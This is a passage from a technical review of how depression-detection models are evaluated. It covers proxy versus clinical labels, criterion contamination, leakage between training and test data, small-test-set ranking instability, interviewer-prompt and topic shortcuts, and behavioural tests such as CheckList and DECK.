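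### Scores by kind of label

Tang and colleagues' pooled correlation between predictions and labels is 0.75 for yes-or-no labels on single posts, 0.53 for yes-or-no labels on people, and 0.25 for the severity of a person's depression. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions account for 56%, 28% and 6% of the variation in the labels. A post's label usually records somebody's judgment of the same words the detector reads, so the detector only has to learn how that person judges them. A person's label more often depends on facts outside the text. Judging people and grading severity are also harder for other reasons, so the labels are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

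Tang and colleagues report that models that used questionnaire or clinical labels performed significantly worse than models that used crowd workers' tags. However, their test statistic (t = −0.12) is inconsistent with the p-value they report, so the size of the difference is unclear.

Zhang and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this. They discarded 253 studies because of non-standard labels. The 15 models they kept had the pooled correlation of 0.605 reported earlier, compared with 0.80 for the best models in Tang and colleagues' studies from 2022 to 2024. However, the two reviews differ in more than their labels, including the kind of text. Zhang and colleagues also expect the correlation in a new study to fall anywhere from 0.14 to 0.85.

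Among the 15 models they reviewed, those labelled with clinicians' diagnoses had a higher correlation (0.688) than those labelled with the PHQ-9 (0.500), and the reviewers recommend clinical labels partly for that reason. However, their table shows that seven of the eight models with clinical labels used transcribed speech, while all seven with PHQ-9 labels used written text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text's source. If the speech comes from a clinical interview, it may even contain the answers on which the clinician based the diagnosis.

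### One hundred and ten people, two interviews each

Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured how much difference that makes. They call an evaluation a "Mirror" if the text consists of answers to the same questions that produced the label. Psychologists call the underlying fault criterion contamination, which means that the outcome to be predicted comes partly from the same information as the prediction. Several published results come from Mirror evaluations or something close to them. In one, an algorithm predicted 393 adults' PHQ-9 totals from their spoken or written answers to the PHQ-9's questions, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual totals.

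Earlier Mirror and non-Mirror studies had used different people and different models, so Li and colleagues held both constant. At a university, 110 participants filled in the PHQ-9 and then sat through two interviews in a row. The first was a life-history interview about education and work, relationships, sleep and eating, health, and the future. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions on the diagnostic criteria for major depression, and the answers gave each person a symptom count from 0 to 10. Three language models, all since superseded, then judged from each transcript separately which of the ten symptoms the person had. GPT-4 Turbo's results were typical:

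| | Diagnostic interview | Life-history interview |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for single symptoms | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with the symptom count | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with the PHQ-9 total | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The results in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the transcript of the diagnostic interview contained the participant's "yes" or "no" to each question, and the label recorded the same answers. The models were in effect scoring those answers a second time. Li and colleagues therefore describe a Mirror result as a test of reliability (whether two scorers agree) and not of validity (whether the score reflects depression). This problem differs from a leak of test data into training, since nobody trained these models on the interviews.

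The diagnostic interview lost its advantage when the comparison was with the PHQ-9, which was a separate measurement. The interview's symptom count had a correlation of only 0.58 with the PHQ-9, so a model that read the interview accurately could not be expected to do much better than 0.53. It is more surprising that the life-history transcripts did equally well, because participants had not been asked to go through their symptoms, although the questions on sleep, eating and mental health came close. Leaving out any one symptom changed the correlations very little.

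With 110 people, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. When Li and colleagues compared rankings instead of totals, all three models did somewhat better with the diagnostic interview (0.61 against 0.55 for GPT-4 Turbo). The precision and recall printed next to the F1 values would give single-class F1 values of about 0.89 and 0.38. The published values are higher, so they are probably averages of some kind, but the gap between the interviews is large with either set of values.

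Some of the models' answers on life histories were counted as errors even though they were reasonable given the text. One participant described healthy eating and no fussiness about food, and the model classified appetite as normal. Minutes later the same person answered "yes" to the diagnostic question about appetite change, so the model's answer was marked wrong. The models also made real errors, often labeling distress as a current symptom when people had described it as over.

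Li and colleagues stress that the weaker result is still strong by the standards of psychology, where a correlation of 0.30 between two methods of measuring the same thing is respectable and one of about 0.40 is large. The three models reached 0.56 to 0.63 from conversations about people's lives. These correlations are fair evidence that the models detect something, but they are less reassuring for decisions about individuals. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates from the life histories accounted for 27% of the variation in symptom counts, compared with 80% for its estimates from the diagnostic interviews.

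The argument for proxy labels is that they allow larger datasets. SWDD has 3,711 users labelled as depressed and more than 19,000 controls, while the median sample among Zhang and colleagues' 15 models was 110 people. Clinical interviews with thousands of social media users would be slow, expensive and ethically delicate. As a compromise, *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* suggests checking the proxy against a clinical measure in a subsample.

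A larger dataset helps with random mistakes in the labels, which tend to cancel out over thousands of users, but not with mistakes that are all skewed in the same direction, as when a group of "patients" includes many campaigners and carers. Among Ernala and colleagues' three proxy datasets, the followers of the support organisation were the largest group, and the model trained on them did worst on patients.

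## How leaks, small test sets and shortcuts raise test scores

Even with sound labels and a suitable metric, a detector can score higher on the test set than it would on new people. Sometimes the same people appear in the training and test data. Sometimes the test set is so small, and researchers have reused it so often, that the ranking of detectors depends largely on chance. And some datasets contain cues that reveal the label but have little to do with depression.

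### The same person in training and test data

Subject leakage occurs when the same person's texts appear in both the training and test data. For example, if a researcher cuts the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews into single speaking turns, shuffles them and sets a fifth aside for testing, nearly every participant will have turns in both sets. All of a participant's turns have the same label. If someone labelled "depressed" in the training data keeps mentioning the army and a bad knee, a detector can classify that person's test turns correctly from those mentions alone, which won't help it with anyone else. Splitting a Twitter dataset by post instead of by author causes the same problem. Keeping all of a person's texts in one set prevents it.

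*Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning* (Danylenko and Unold, 2025) assessed 66 papers that use DAIC-WOZ to predict PHQ-8 totals. At least six had this leak. Another 16 described their data preparation too vaguely to rule it out, so the share could be from 9% to 33%.

They also measured the leak's effect by setting aside a fifth of the participants and training models on the rest with cross-validation, dividing the data either by person or by utterance. They scored the models by R², the share of the variation in PHQ-8 totals that the predictions account for. R² is 0 for a model that always guesses the average and negative for one that does worse. With sound recordings, R² in cross-validation was −0.25 when they divided by person and 0.26 when they divided by utterance, so the leak made a useless model look promising. On the participants set aside at the start, the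 models trained with the leak did worse than those trained without it.

The effect on transcripts was much smaller. The leak raised R² a little, but the average error fell only from 4.76 to 4.51 points, a drop that was not statistically significant. A voice probably identifies a speaker better than a few transcribed sentences do. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect for speech. The study kept the test recordings and the amount of training data the same, and varied only whether the training data included other recordings of the test speakers. One model's accuracy was 97.65% with the overlap and 58.74% without it. With the overlap, the model's internal representations were also enough to identify the speaker, out of 38 people, 91% of the time.

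Writing style can identify people too. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites research by Soldaini and colleagues in which splitting the data by post instead of by author could raise scores on authorship tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points, because models learned the style of particular users. The effect probably depends on how many texts each person contributes and how distinctive their writing is.

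Having the same people in the training and test data lowered the measured error substantially in an early study with few people and a lot of text from each. In *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues (2018) reran published methods for predicting people's daily mood, wellbeing and stress, which are related to depression but are not diagnoses. One dataset held posts, private messages and phone records from 27 people who filled in daily questionnaires. The wellbeing scale ran from 14 to 70 points. When each person's days were spread over both training and test data, the typical error (the root mean squared error) was 8.0 points. For people absent from the training data, it was 10.6 points. A model that received only an ID number for each person, and no text, had an error of 6.5 points.

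The ID number worked so well because some people are usually happier than others, so knowing who someone is gives a good estimate of their score on any given day. Tsakalidis and colleagues also tried the easier task of telling high-scoring days from low-scoring ones. For people who weren't in the training data, accuracy was between 42% and 50% on the four measures, no better than tossing a coin.

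Data from a single person can also leak between the training and test sets. One published method predicted a person's state on a given day from a summary of the previous 14 days. Two neighbouring days then share 13 days of input, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can match them. Tsakalidis and colleagues replaced the input with random numbers. For positive mood, the model's sensitivity was 64% with both the real data and the random numbers.

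### Copies of the same post

Developers often enlarge a small class with augmented posts, copies in which software has replaced some words with synonyms or deleted a few. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) examined 262,276 Reddit records, of which 113,081 were such copies. Under an ordinary random split, 50.2% of all test records, and 94.7% of those labelled as depression, came from the same original post as at least one training record.

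A standard search for near-duplicates misses many leaked records. It flagged 29.1% of the test records, but 30.0% of the records it didn't flag still shared an original post with the training data. Developers can prevent this by splitting the original posts first, then adding copies only to the training set. Boulila and colleagues cite a study by Hammad and Rababah in which this change lowered macro-F1 from about 0.96 to 0.67.

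Some datasets lack the information needed to check for leaks. AlSaad, Alshakhs and Thomas (2026), in *Depression subtype classification from social media posts*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort 14,983 tweets into five types of depression and "no depression", and reported a macro-F1 of 0.957. They made sure that no identical tweet was in both the training and test sets, but they could not check for shared authors because the dataset has no user IDs. They warn that the score may reflect wording peculiar to the dataset. Boulila and colleagues could not check for shared authors either, because the usernames were missing from their merged file.

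### Fifty-six people and 96 detectors

E-DAIC, the extended version of DAIC-WOZ, has 275 participants, officially split into 163 for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. With only 56 people in the test set, each misclassified person lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and an accuracy of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

Reusing such a small test set makes the problem worse, because the best published score is partly due to luck. If 96 detectors were each right about 75% of people in the long run and their errors were independent, the best of them would be expected to score about 88% on a test set of 56 people. Real detectors tend to fail on the same people, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

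In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke measured how stable model rankings on E-DAIC are. They built 96 configurations by combining eight sets of inputs (text, sound, video and mixtures of them), two ways of summarising a person's speaking turns and six learning algorithms. They scored each configuration twice, once by five-fold cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test set and once on the 56 people in it. The best configuration in cross-validation came 20th on the official test, and the best on the official test came 41st in cross-validation. No configuration was in the top three of both rankings, and about a quarter of all pairs of configurations were in the opposite order in the second ranking.

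Ishikawa and Duke then used the bootstrap, a resampling method, to see how much the official ranking depended on which people were in the test set. In each round, they randomly drew 56 names from the 56 test participants, putting each name back before drawing the next, so some people came up two or three times and more than a third did not come up at all. They then recalculated all 96 scores on this altered group and ranked the configurations again. The official winner came first in only 32.3% of 4,000 rounds, and its rank was usually between 1 and 19. If anything, these results overstate how reliably it would win, because every round drew on the same 56 people on whom it had already won.

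Many of the 96 configurations differed only in detail, so similar scores were to be expected. Ishikawa and Duke also note that the people in the official test set may differ from those in the training set, which would change the rankings for a reason other than chance. They conclude only that the split cannot support claims about differences of a few points.

Choosing a model on a small development set has a similar effect. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) tried several setups of a detector that reads only the participants' words and kept the one that did best on the 35 development interviews of DAIC-WOZ. Its macro-F1 was 0.85 on those interviews and 0.59 on the 47 test interviews. Many papers would have reported only the first figure. Of the 66 papers that Danylenko and Unold assessed, only 20 reported results on a separate test set, and 54 relied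 on a single training run. Because training involves random steps, results can vary between runs. Boulila and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa model three times and got macro-F1 scores from 0.799 to 0.835 on the same test posts. That spread was larger than most of the differences between the model types they compared.

To get a steadier estimate for E-DAIC, Ishikawa and Duke trained on 274 people, tested on the one left out, and repeated this until each of the 275 had been the test person. Neither a leak between people nor a lucky choice of test set can raise the score under this procedure, although choosing among many models still could. They compared three detectors:

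| Detector | Depressed people flagged (of 86) | Others wrongly flagged (of 189) | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the participants' words | 43 | 48 | 0.621 | 0.647 |
| Large language model, prompted to estimate PHQ-8 answers | 58 | 51 | 0.686 | 0.825 |
| Both combined | 54 | 34 | 0.723 | 0.768 |

According to Ishikawa and Duke, 0.723 is the highest macro-F1 reported for E-DAIC under this procedure. It corresponds to an accuracy of 76%, compared with 69% for never flagging anyone. Watawana and colleagues list an earlier detector, which used only the participants' words, with a macro-F1 of 0.80 on the official development set. The models differ, so the gap is not an exact measure of the inflation. The combined detector also had a lower AUC than the language model alone, so even under strict testing, which model ranks higher depends on the metric.

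### Forums and topics

A strict split does not help if the training and test data share a misleading cue, called a shortcut. A shortcut predicts the label in one dataset without reflecting the condition the label stands for, and training rewards a detector for using it.

Datasets built from Reddit forums are especially prone to shortcuts. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) compares posts from forums on depression, anxiety and other conditions with control posts from forums on politics, sports, bicycle touring and confidence. Models reached an F1 of up to 99.54% at telling the two groups apart. But the groups differ in many ways. Links appear in 26.1% of the control posts and 3.0% of the mental health posts. If the groups are the same size, a program that labels every post with a link as a control post will be right about 90%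 of those posts. The mental health posts also contain three times as many pronouns, as one would expect when people write about themselves rather than about topics such as politics.

Hasan and Saquer, describing a related dataset with the same control forums, argue that the variety of topics prevents a model from relying on subject matter. Variety does stop a model from learning that cycling means "well", but the model can still learn that any discussion of mental health means "ill", because none of the control forums is about illness. F1 remained at 95.96% on posts from forums that were absent from training, which is some evidence that the model did not overfit to particular forums. The result is less useful for judging whether the model relies on topic, because the test again compared forums such as social anxiety with forums such as travel and geopolitics. A harder test would include people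 without depression who write about a depressed relative, a bad week or their work as a nurse.

One way to look for shortcuts is to hide obvious words and measure how far the scores fall. When Boulila and colleagues masked the names of conditions and related words in their test posts, macro-F1 across four conditions fell from 0.844 to 0.753. For depression alone, F1 fell from 0.758 to 0.711. *DepressionAgent* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a system that analyses video blogs. Removing explicit depression terms from the transcript lowered its accuracy from 92.43% to 90.17%. Neither detector was therefore just searching for the word "depression". They may still have relied on the topic, because a post about therapists, tablets and sick leave is recognisable without that word. The video system also kept its sound and images, which may have made up for some of the missing words.

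### The interviewer's questions

In the DAIC-WOZ dataset's interviews, a hidden human operator chose what the on-screen interviewer, Ellie, would say from a list of 191 prompts. Many developers include these prompts in a detector's input because an answer such as "yes" means little without its question. *DAIC-WOZ* (Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024), a paper named after the dataset, tests a detector that receives only the prompts.

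They trained two kinds of model, each in one version that read only the participants' words and another that read only Ellie's. One was a Longformer, a relative of BERT for long documents, and the other was a graph network, which links words to the interviews that contain them. On the 35 evaluation interviews, the results were as follows:

| Model | Participants' words only (macro-F1) | Ellie's words only (macro-F1) |
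|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Models given none of the participants' words did at least as well as models given all of them. Burdisso and colleagues traced the cue that made this possible to the second half of the interviews, where Ellie, the interviewer, asks about past mental health problems. If a participant mentions a past diagnosis of depression, Ellie asks follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". These questions tend to reveal the participant's label. A Longformer trained on only the second half of Ellie's prompts scored 0.84, as high as one trained on all of them, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

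Burdisso and colleagues raised the macro-F1 to 0.90, the highest result at the time for a detector using only text from this dataset, by flagging people only when both versions of the graph network flagged them. They did this deliberately to show how much the shortcut could raise scores. The published F1 values imply that, on 35 interviews, the graph network made five errors with the participants' words, four with Ellie's and three with the combination, so only two errors separate first place from third. The evidence that Ellie's words work *better* than the participants' is therefore weak for the graph network. It is somewhat stronger for the Longformer, which made nine errors with the participants' words and five with Ellie's. The main finding does not depend on Ellie's words being better.

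Watawana and colleagues, including Burdisso, later repeated the comparison on other data. The effect was strongest in ANDROIDS, an Italian dataset of 116 people in which human interviewers were told to say as little as possible. A Longformer had a macro-F1 of 0.98 with the interviewers' words and 0.79 with the participants'. On the official DAIC-WOZ test set, the Longformer did worse with Ellie's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68), while the graph network did slightly better with Ellie's (0.62 against 0.59). So the shortcut is real, but its effect on scores varies with the model and the test set.

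The follow-up questions indirectly show that the participant reported a past diagnosis, which a doctor would want to know. But this cue depends on one interviewer's habits. It would not exist in a diary, and it would change if another interviewer asked everybody about therapy or nobody. At least 28 of the 66 papers in Danylenko and Unold's review used the interviewer's turns as input. Among the five papers that met the review's reporting standards, the detectors with the lowest errors used those turns. The language model in Ishikawa and Duke's test was also given both sides of the conversation. They argue that it could not learn the shortcut in the usual way, because it had not been trained on the dataset's labels.

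### Talk of symptoms as evidence

Even with the interviewer's words removed, a detector can still respond to the topic being discussed. Ishikawa and Duke tested this by comparing passages from the same person. They had a language model rate short stretches of each E-DAIC participant's speech from 0 to 3 for depression-related content. They then used the ratings to assemble one symptom-dense and one symptom-light passage per person, each with at least ten seconds of speech. The two passages share a speaker and a label, so a detector that measured a stable property of the speaker would score both similarly.

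The text detector scored the symptom-dense passages 0.42 higher on average. With a cut-off of 0.5, a rise of that size would turn a score of 0.3 from a "no" into a "yes". The audio detector's score barely changed (−0.004). The pattern was the same in all five training runs, although a different way of rating the passages could change the size of the gap. A detector that had learned very little would also give both kinds of passage similar scores, so the audio result does not show that the audio detector had found a deeper sign of depression.

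One objection is that a detector should respond to talk of symptoms, since clinicians diagnose depression largely from the symptoms people report. Ishikawa and Duke accept this and say that the signal is not necessarily invalid. Some researchers apply the word "shortcut" broadly. *DepFlow* (2026), for instance, applies it to the link between negative wording and depression in DAIC-WOZ, where 36.2% of depressed participants' utterances were negative, compared with 30.2% of other participants'. Calling this link a shortcut seems too strong, because depression plausibly leads people to talk more negatively.

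The reply works only if the detector distinguishes having symptoms from talking about them, and the audit's figures give some reason to doubt that it does. Only 86 of the 275 participants were depressed. Even if all 86 had gone from a score of 0 to 1, the average score for the whole group would have risen by 0.31. It actually rose by 0.42, so the scores of participants without depression must have risen too, by at least 0.16 on average. Some of that rise is reasonable, because people below the questionnaire's cut-off can have symptoms. But a well person who is asked about sleep and mood will tend to get a higher score than the same person talking about work.

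The opposite error affects depressed people who do not name their symptoms. In the data for *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025), 27% of the depressed samples contained no form of the word "depression". *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024) found that GPT-4, now long superseded, estimated low mood, loss of interest and suicidal thoughts more accurately when people mentioned them explicitly. The correlation between its estimates and people's questionnaire scores was at least 0.25 higher than when it had to infer the symptom. People who do not recognise their depression, or who hide it, are less likely to mention it, and doctors are also most likely to miss them.

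A benchmark can hide this weakness if most of its depressed writers name their condition. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the depressed writers who mention depression and 50% of those who do not. If 27% never mention it, as in that dataset, the overall sensitivity is 83%, even though the detector misses half of that 27%.

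## What tests of single behaviours found in accurate models

Benchmark accuracy is an average over the test set, so it can hide a failure on one kind of text. A behavioural test checks one expected behaviour at a time. The tester edits a text in a way that should have a predictable effect on the model's score, for example by adding "I feel tired all the time" to a post, and checks how the score changes.

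### CheckList's three types of test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took the idea from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs without looking at its code. Their method, CheckList, has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with an obvious right answer. A program that rates opinions should class "I didn't love the food" as negative.
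- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the output one way, or at least not the other way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its rating more positive. The test allows for small fluctuations and fails only if the rating moves the wrong way by more than 0.1.

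Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on programs for sentiment analysis, which sort texts into positive, negative and neutral. They tested commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models that had accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard benchmark. Several of the tests cover things a depression detector also has to handle. These were the failure rates:

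| Behaviour | Example | Commercial products | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative word | "It isn't a lousy customer service" | 19–54% | 13% | 3% |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 90–100% | 85% | 7% |
| Feelings that have changed | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 37–42% | 19% | 11% |
| The writer's view against other people's | "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional" | 45–68% | 39% | 30% |

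BERT and RoBERTa differed by only two points in benchmark accuracy, but BERT failed 85% of the tests with a negation at the end, while RoBERTa failed 7%.

### DECK's 23 tests for depression detectors

Novikova and Shkaruta adapted CheckList for depression in their 2022 study DECK (short for Depression Checklist). They wrote that very few earlier studies had checked whether detectors learn the specific signs of depression. Two of DECK's 23 tests are invariance tests, which replace "he" with "she" or the reverse and check that the classifier's answer stays the same.

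Four minimum functionality tests are also about pronouns, because earlier research had linked frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" to depression. Three of them replace these words with forms of "they", "he" or "she" in texts labelled non-depressed, and the detector fails if it flags the result. The fourth replaces third-person pronouns with first-person ones in texts labelled depressed, and the detector fails if it does not flag the result.

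The other 17 tests are directional. Each adds a sentence about one of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms to the end of a text. In nine tests, the sentence expresses a symptom, such as "I have insomnia" or "I feel like a failure", and the detector fails if its score for "depressed" drops by more than 0.1. In the other eight, the sentence indicates that a symptom is absent, such as "I feel rested and full of energy", and the detector fails if its score rises by more than 0.1.

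Novikova and Shkaruta used three datasets:

- The *self-diagnosis tweets* are 23,454 tweets, about half of them by users who had announced a diagnosis of depression. All of these users' tweets from the month before the announcement carry the label "depressed". The test set has 2,476 tweets.
- The *disease tweets* are 273 tweets labelled as depressed and 273 about five other diseases. The test set has 57 tweets.
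- The third is DAIC-WOZ, split into single utterances.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on each dataset. BERT and ALBERT did no better than chance on DAIC-WOZ, which left seven trained detectors. All three models are now old, so the results describe detectors of that period. The tests also used only the best version of each detector. BERT's accuracy on the self-diagnosis tweets averaged 58% over six training runs, but the tested version had 75%.

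### The published results

Swapping "he" and "she" almost never changed a model's answer, with pass rates between 94.5% and 100%. Novikova and Shkaruta caution that this does not rule out other kinds of gender bias. The tests also seem to have covered the whole test set, which would inflate the pass rates because a tweet that contains neither pronoun passes automatically.

Pass rates on the minimum functionality tests for pronouns had a 72% correlation with ordinary accuracy, but pass rates on the 17 symptom tests had only a 1.6% correlation with the standard metrics. A developer who chose a detector by its accuracy would therefore have learned almost nothing about how it reacts to symptoms. However, with only seven detectors, a correlation near zero is weak evidence that there is no relationship.

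The average pass rates by type of symptom were as follows:

| Added sentence is about | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, interest, self-worth or concentration (8 tests) | 67.4% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Sleep, energy, appetite or movement (7 tests) | 68.8% | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| Suicidal thoughts (2 tests) | 56.5% | 70.5% | 65.9% |

All three models did worst on tests of suicidal thoughts. With BERT trained on the self-diagnosis tweets, adding "I want to kill myself" or "I wish I were dead" lowered the score for "depressed" by more than 0.1 in 63% of tweets. Positive sentences often raised this model's score when they should have lowered it. "I love doing all my activities!" raised it by more than 0.1 in 64% of tweets, and "I have no problems with my appetite" did so in 65%.

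For ALBERT, however, the gap between suicidal thoughts and the next-worst group is half a percentage point, and the suicidal-thoughts category has only two tests. RoBERTa's figure for bodily symptoms includes a pass rate of 0.97% for "People say I keep a good pace" on DAIC-WOZ, where most of the other reassuring sentences passed more than 99.9% of the time. That may be a misprint for 97%, which would raise the average from 72% to 77%. On the self-diagnosis tweets alone, all three models still do worst on suicidal thoughts, but only BERT does so by a clear margin (42%, against 64% to 65% for the other two groups).

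### Do the detectors rely on "I" and "me"?

Novikova and Shkaruta conclude from the 72% correlation that the detectors rely on first-person pronouns, but this does not follow, because pass rates would correlate with accuracy even if the detectors ignored pronouns. A detector that ignored them would give the same answers before and after the swap, so its pass rate would equal its specificity on non-depressed texts and its sensitivity on depressed texts.

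The test of reliance is how much the answers change, and the published figures are enough to work that out. The study's AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so together with the accuracy and the class sizes it gives both. On the self-diagnosis tweets, the comparison looks like this:

| Model | Non-depressed tweets left unflagged: original | With "I" and "me" replaced | Depressed tweets flagged: original | With "I" and "me" put in |
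|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75% | 74–76% | 76% | 76% |
| RoBERTa | 67% | 69–70% | 86% | 86% |
| ALBERT | 60% | 60–62% | 82% | 82% |

Removing every "I" and "me" raised RoBERTa's specificity by two or three points and hardly affected the other two models. Some tweets contain no such pronouns, which limits how large the change could be. Even so, these detectors seem to have mostly ignored pronouns.

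One of the pronoun-swap results for DAIC-WOZ is probably wrong. The pass rate on depressed utterances is 91.96% in one table and 100% in another, and neither is plausible for a detector that flagged only 8% of those utterances before the swap.

### What a pass on a symptom test means

A detector that ignored all the added sentences would pass all 17 symptom tests, because its score would never move the wrong way, so a high pass rate can be misleading. The RoBERTa model trained on DAIC-WOZ was nearly useless as a detector, but its average pass rate on the symptom tests was 80%, the highest of the seven models. The RoBERTa model with 100% accuracy on the disease tweets averaged 69%.

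The DAIC-WOZ model also reacted in nearly the same way to very different symptoms. For eight of the nine tests that add a symptom, its pass rate was between 77.7% and 78.1%, whether the added sentence was about sleep, failure or suicide. It may have been reacting to short utterances becoming longer. Novikova and Shkaruta checked for an effect of length and found that texts that failed were about as long as texts that passed. But this does not rule out the effect, because nearly every text grew by one short sentence. A better check would be to add a neutral sentence, such as "I bought a new kettle", and see whether the score changes as much.

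On the disease tweets, pass rates depended on how many alternative sentences a test could add and hardly at all on what the sentences meant. Eight of the tests add the same single sentence to every tweet. Two of those sentences describe a symptom and six describe its absence, so the two groups have opposite rules for failing. RoBERTa passed each of these eight tests on exactly 41 of the 57 tweets. On the four tests that draw on three alternative sentences, it passed on 34 or 35 tweets, again regardless of which way the score was supposed to move. BERT and ALBERT show much the same pattern. An analysis that compared altered tweets with the wrong originals would produce this pattern, though the published figures cannot show whether that happened. Either way, the symptom results for this dataset are weak evidence of how the models respond to symptoms.

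Novikova and Shkaruta's choice of sentences also affects the results. They ran candidate sentences through their three models and kept those that most of the models classified as depressed, with a median score above 0.5. This step removed the test for good sleep, leaving 17 of the 18 symptom tests. It also removed symptom descriptions that the models did not recognise, which would have been the most informative failures. The remaining failures are harder to explain as gaps in vocabulary. For example, most of the models classified "I want to kill myself" as depressed when it stood alone, yet adding it to a tweet often lowered BERT's score.

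The best evidence that the symptom tests measure something useful comes from an earlier account of the project by NoOverfitting Lab. Among models trained on the self-diagnosis tweets, BERT did best on the tests that add a symptom, followed by RoBERTa and then ALBERT. The models ranked in the same order on other datasets that were not too different from the training data, although RoBERTa had the highest ordinary accuracy. The 2022 results show the same order. However, two rankings of three models agree by chance one time in six, and the 2022 F1 scores on the other datasets were within three points of each other.

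### Perfect accuracy on 57 tweets

RoBERTa and ALBERT both had an accuracy and an F1 of 100% on the disease tweets. On the other two datasets, the F1 of these same models was between 13% and 53%:

| Trained on the disease tweets | F1 on the disease tweets | F1 on the self-diagnosis tweets | F1 on DAIC-WOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 100% | 52.6% | 37.5% |
| RoBERTa | 100% | 44.5% | 13.1% |

The 100% result is the weaker evidence of the two, partly because it comes from only 57 tweets. A model with a true error rate of 5% would get all 57 right about one time in twenty. The task was also unusually easy because the non-depressed tweets were about cancer, strokes, heart attacks, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease. A model could separate the groups by the name of the disease without learning anything about how depressed people write.

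The 13.1% may be a mistake, because it matches to two decimals the F1 of the RoBERTa model trained and tested on DAIC-WOZ, and another table in the study gives 24.04% for the same comparison. Some of the fall would also have occurred with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, because depressed cases are rarer in DAIC-WOZ. Even so, both models had a lower F1 on both datasets than flagging every text would have given (69.0% on the self-diagnosis tweets and 45.9% on DAIC-WOZ).

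### Retraining on the test sentences

Novikova and Shkaruta then used the tests to try to improve the detectors. For each model, they took the symptom tests with below-average pass rates and added the sentences from those tests to texts in the training and development data. They retrained the models and tested them on the datasets not used for training. F1 rose in all 14 comparisons. The largest gain was from 11.8% to 65.7%, for RoBERTa trained on DAIC-WOZ and tested on the self-diagnosis tweets.

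These gains look much smaller next to the F1 of a detector that always answers "depressed":

| Tested on | Comparisons | F1 after retraining | F1 of always answering "depressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-diagnosis tweets | 4 | 51.8–69.0% | 69.0% |
| DAIC-WOZ | 6 | 38.8–45.9% | 45.9% |
| Disease tweets | 4 | 70.2–80.0% | about 67% |

None of the ten results on the two larger test sets beats the F1 a detector would get by flagging every text. RoBERTa trained on the disease tweets has the best result on both sets, and its scores match that baseline to two decimals (68.96% and 45.89%). Retraining almost certainly raised its F1 by making it flag all or nearly all the texts in both sets, which left it useless as a detector.

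The other gains are harder to interpret because the study does not report precision or recall for the retrained models. A program that flagged 88% of the self-diagnosis tweets at random would have an F1 of about 65.7%, the same as the model with the largest gain. That model may have learned something about symptoms, or it may only have started to flag far more tweets. The four results on the disease tweets are better than the baseline, and RoBERTa's rise from 70.7% to 80.0% may well be a real improvement, but that test set has only 57 tweets.

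The size of the gain also depends on the baseline used. Before retraining, BERT trained on the disease tweets had an F1 on DAIC-WOZ of 36.6% in one table and 14.2% in another. After retraining, its F1 was 41.1%, a gain of either 4.5 or 26.9 points.

DECK is therefore more convincing as a method than as a set of results. Novikova and Shkaruta stress that passing a test does not prove a strength, although failing one reveals a weakness, and that the tests should supplement the usual metrics. They also warn that detectors may be overconfident about non-depressed text and underconfident about depressed text. The study's best evidence of a specific fault is BERT's behaviour on the self-diagnosis tweets, where cheerful sentences raised the score and suicidal ones lowered it.

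### Negation in newer language models

Only the word "no" makes "I have no problems with my appetite" reassuring. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that large language models still make mistakes with such words. The study asked eight models a set of questions, then asked them again with a word such as "not" or "never" inserted. Among questions that a model had first answered correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, which is like answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

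These questions are odd, and people might struggle with them too. The negation in "I am not hopeless" is ordinary, so the failure rate on posts about depression could be far lower. The conditions under which models fail may carry over to depression detectors better than the failure rates do. Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident models had been in an answer, the more likely they were to repeat it. If detectors behave similarly, they will misread negation most often when it applies to the phrases most strongly associated with depression, as in "I never think about killing myself".

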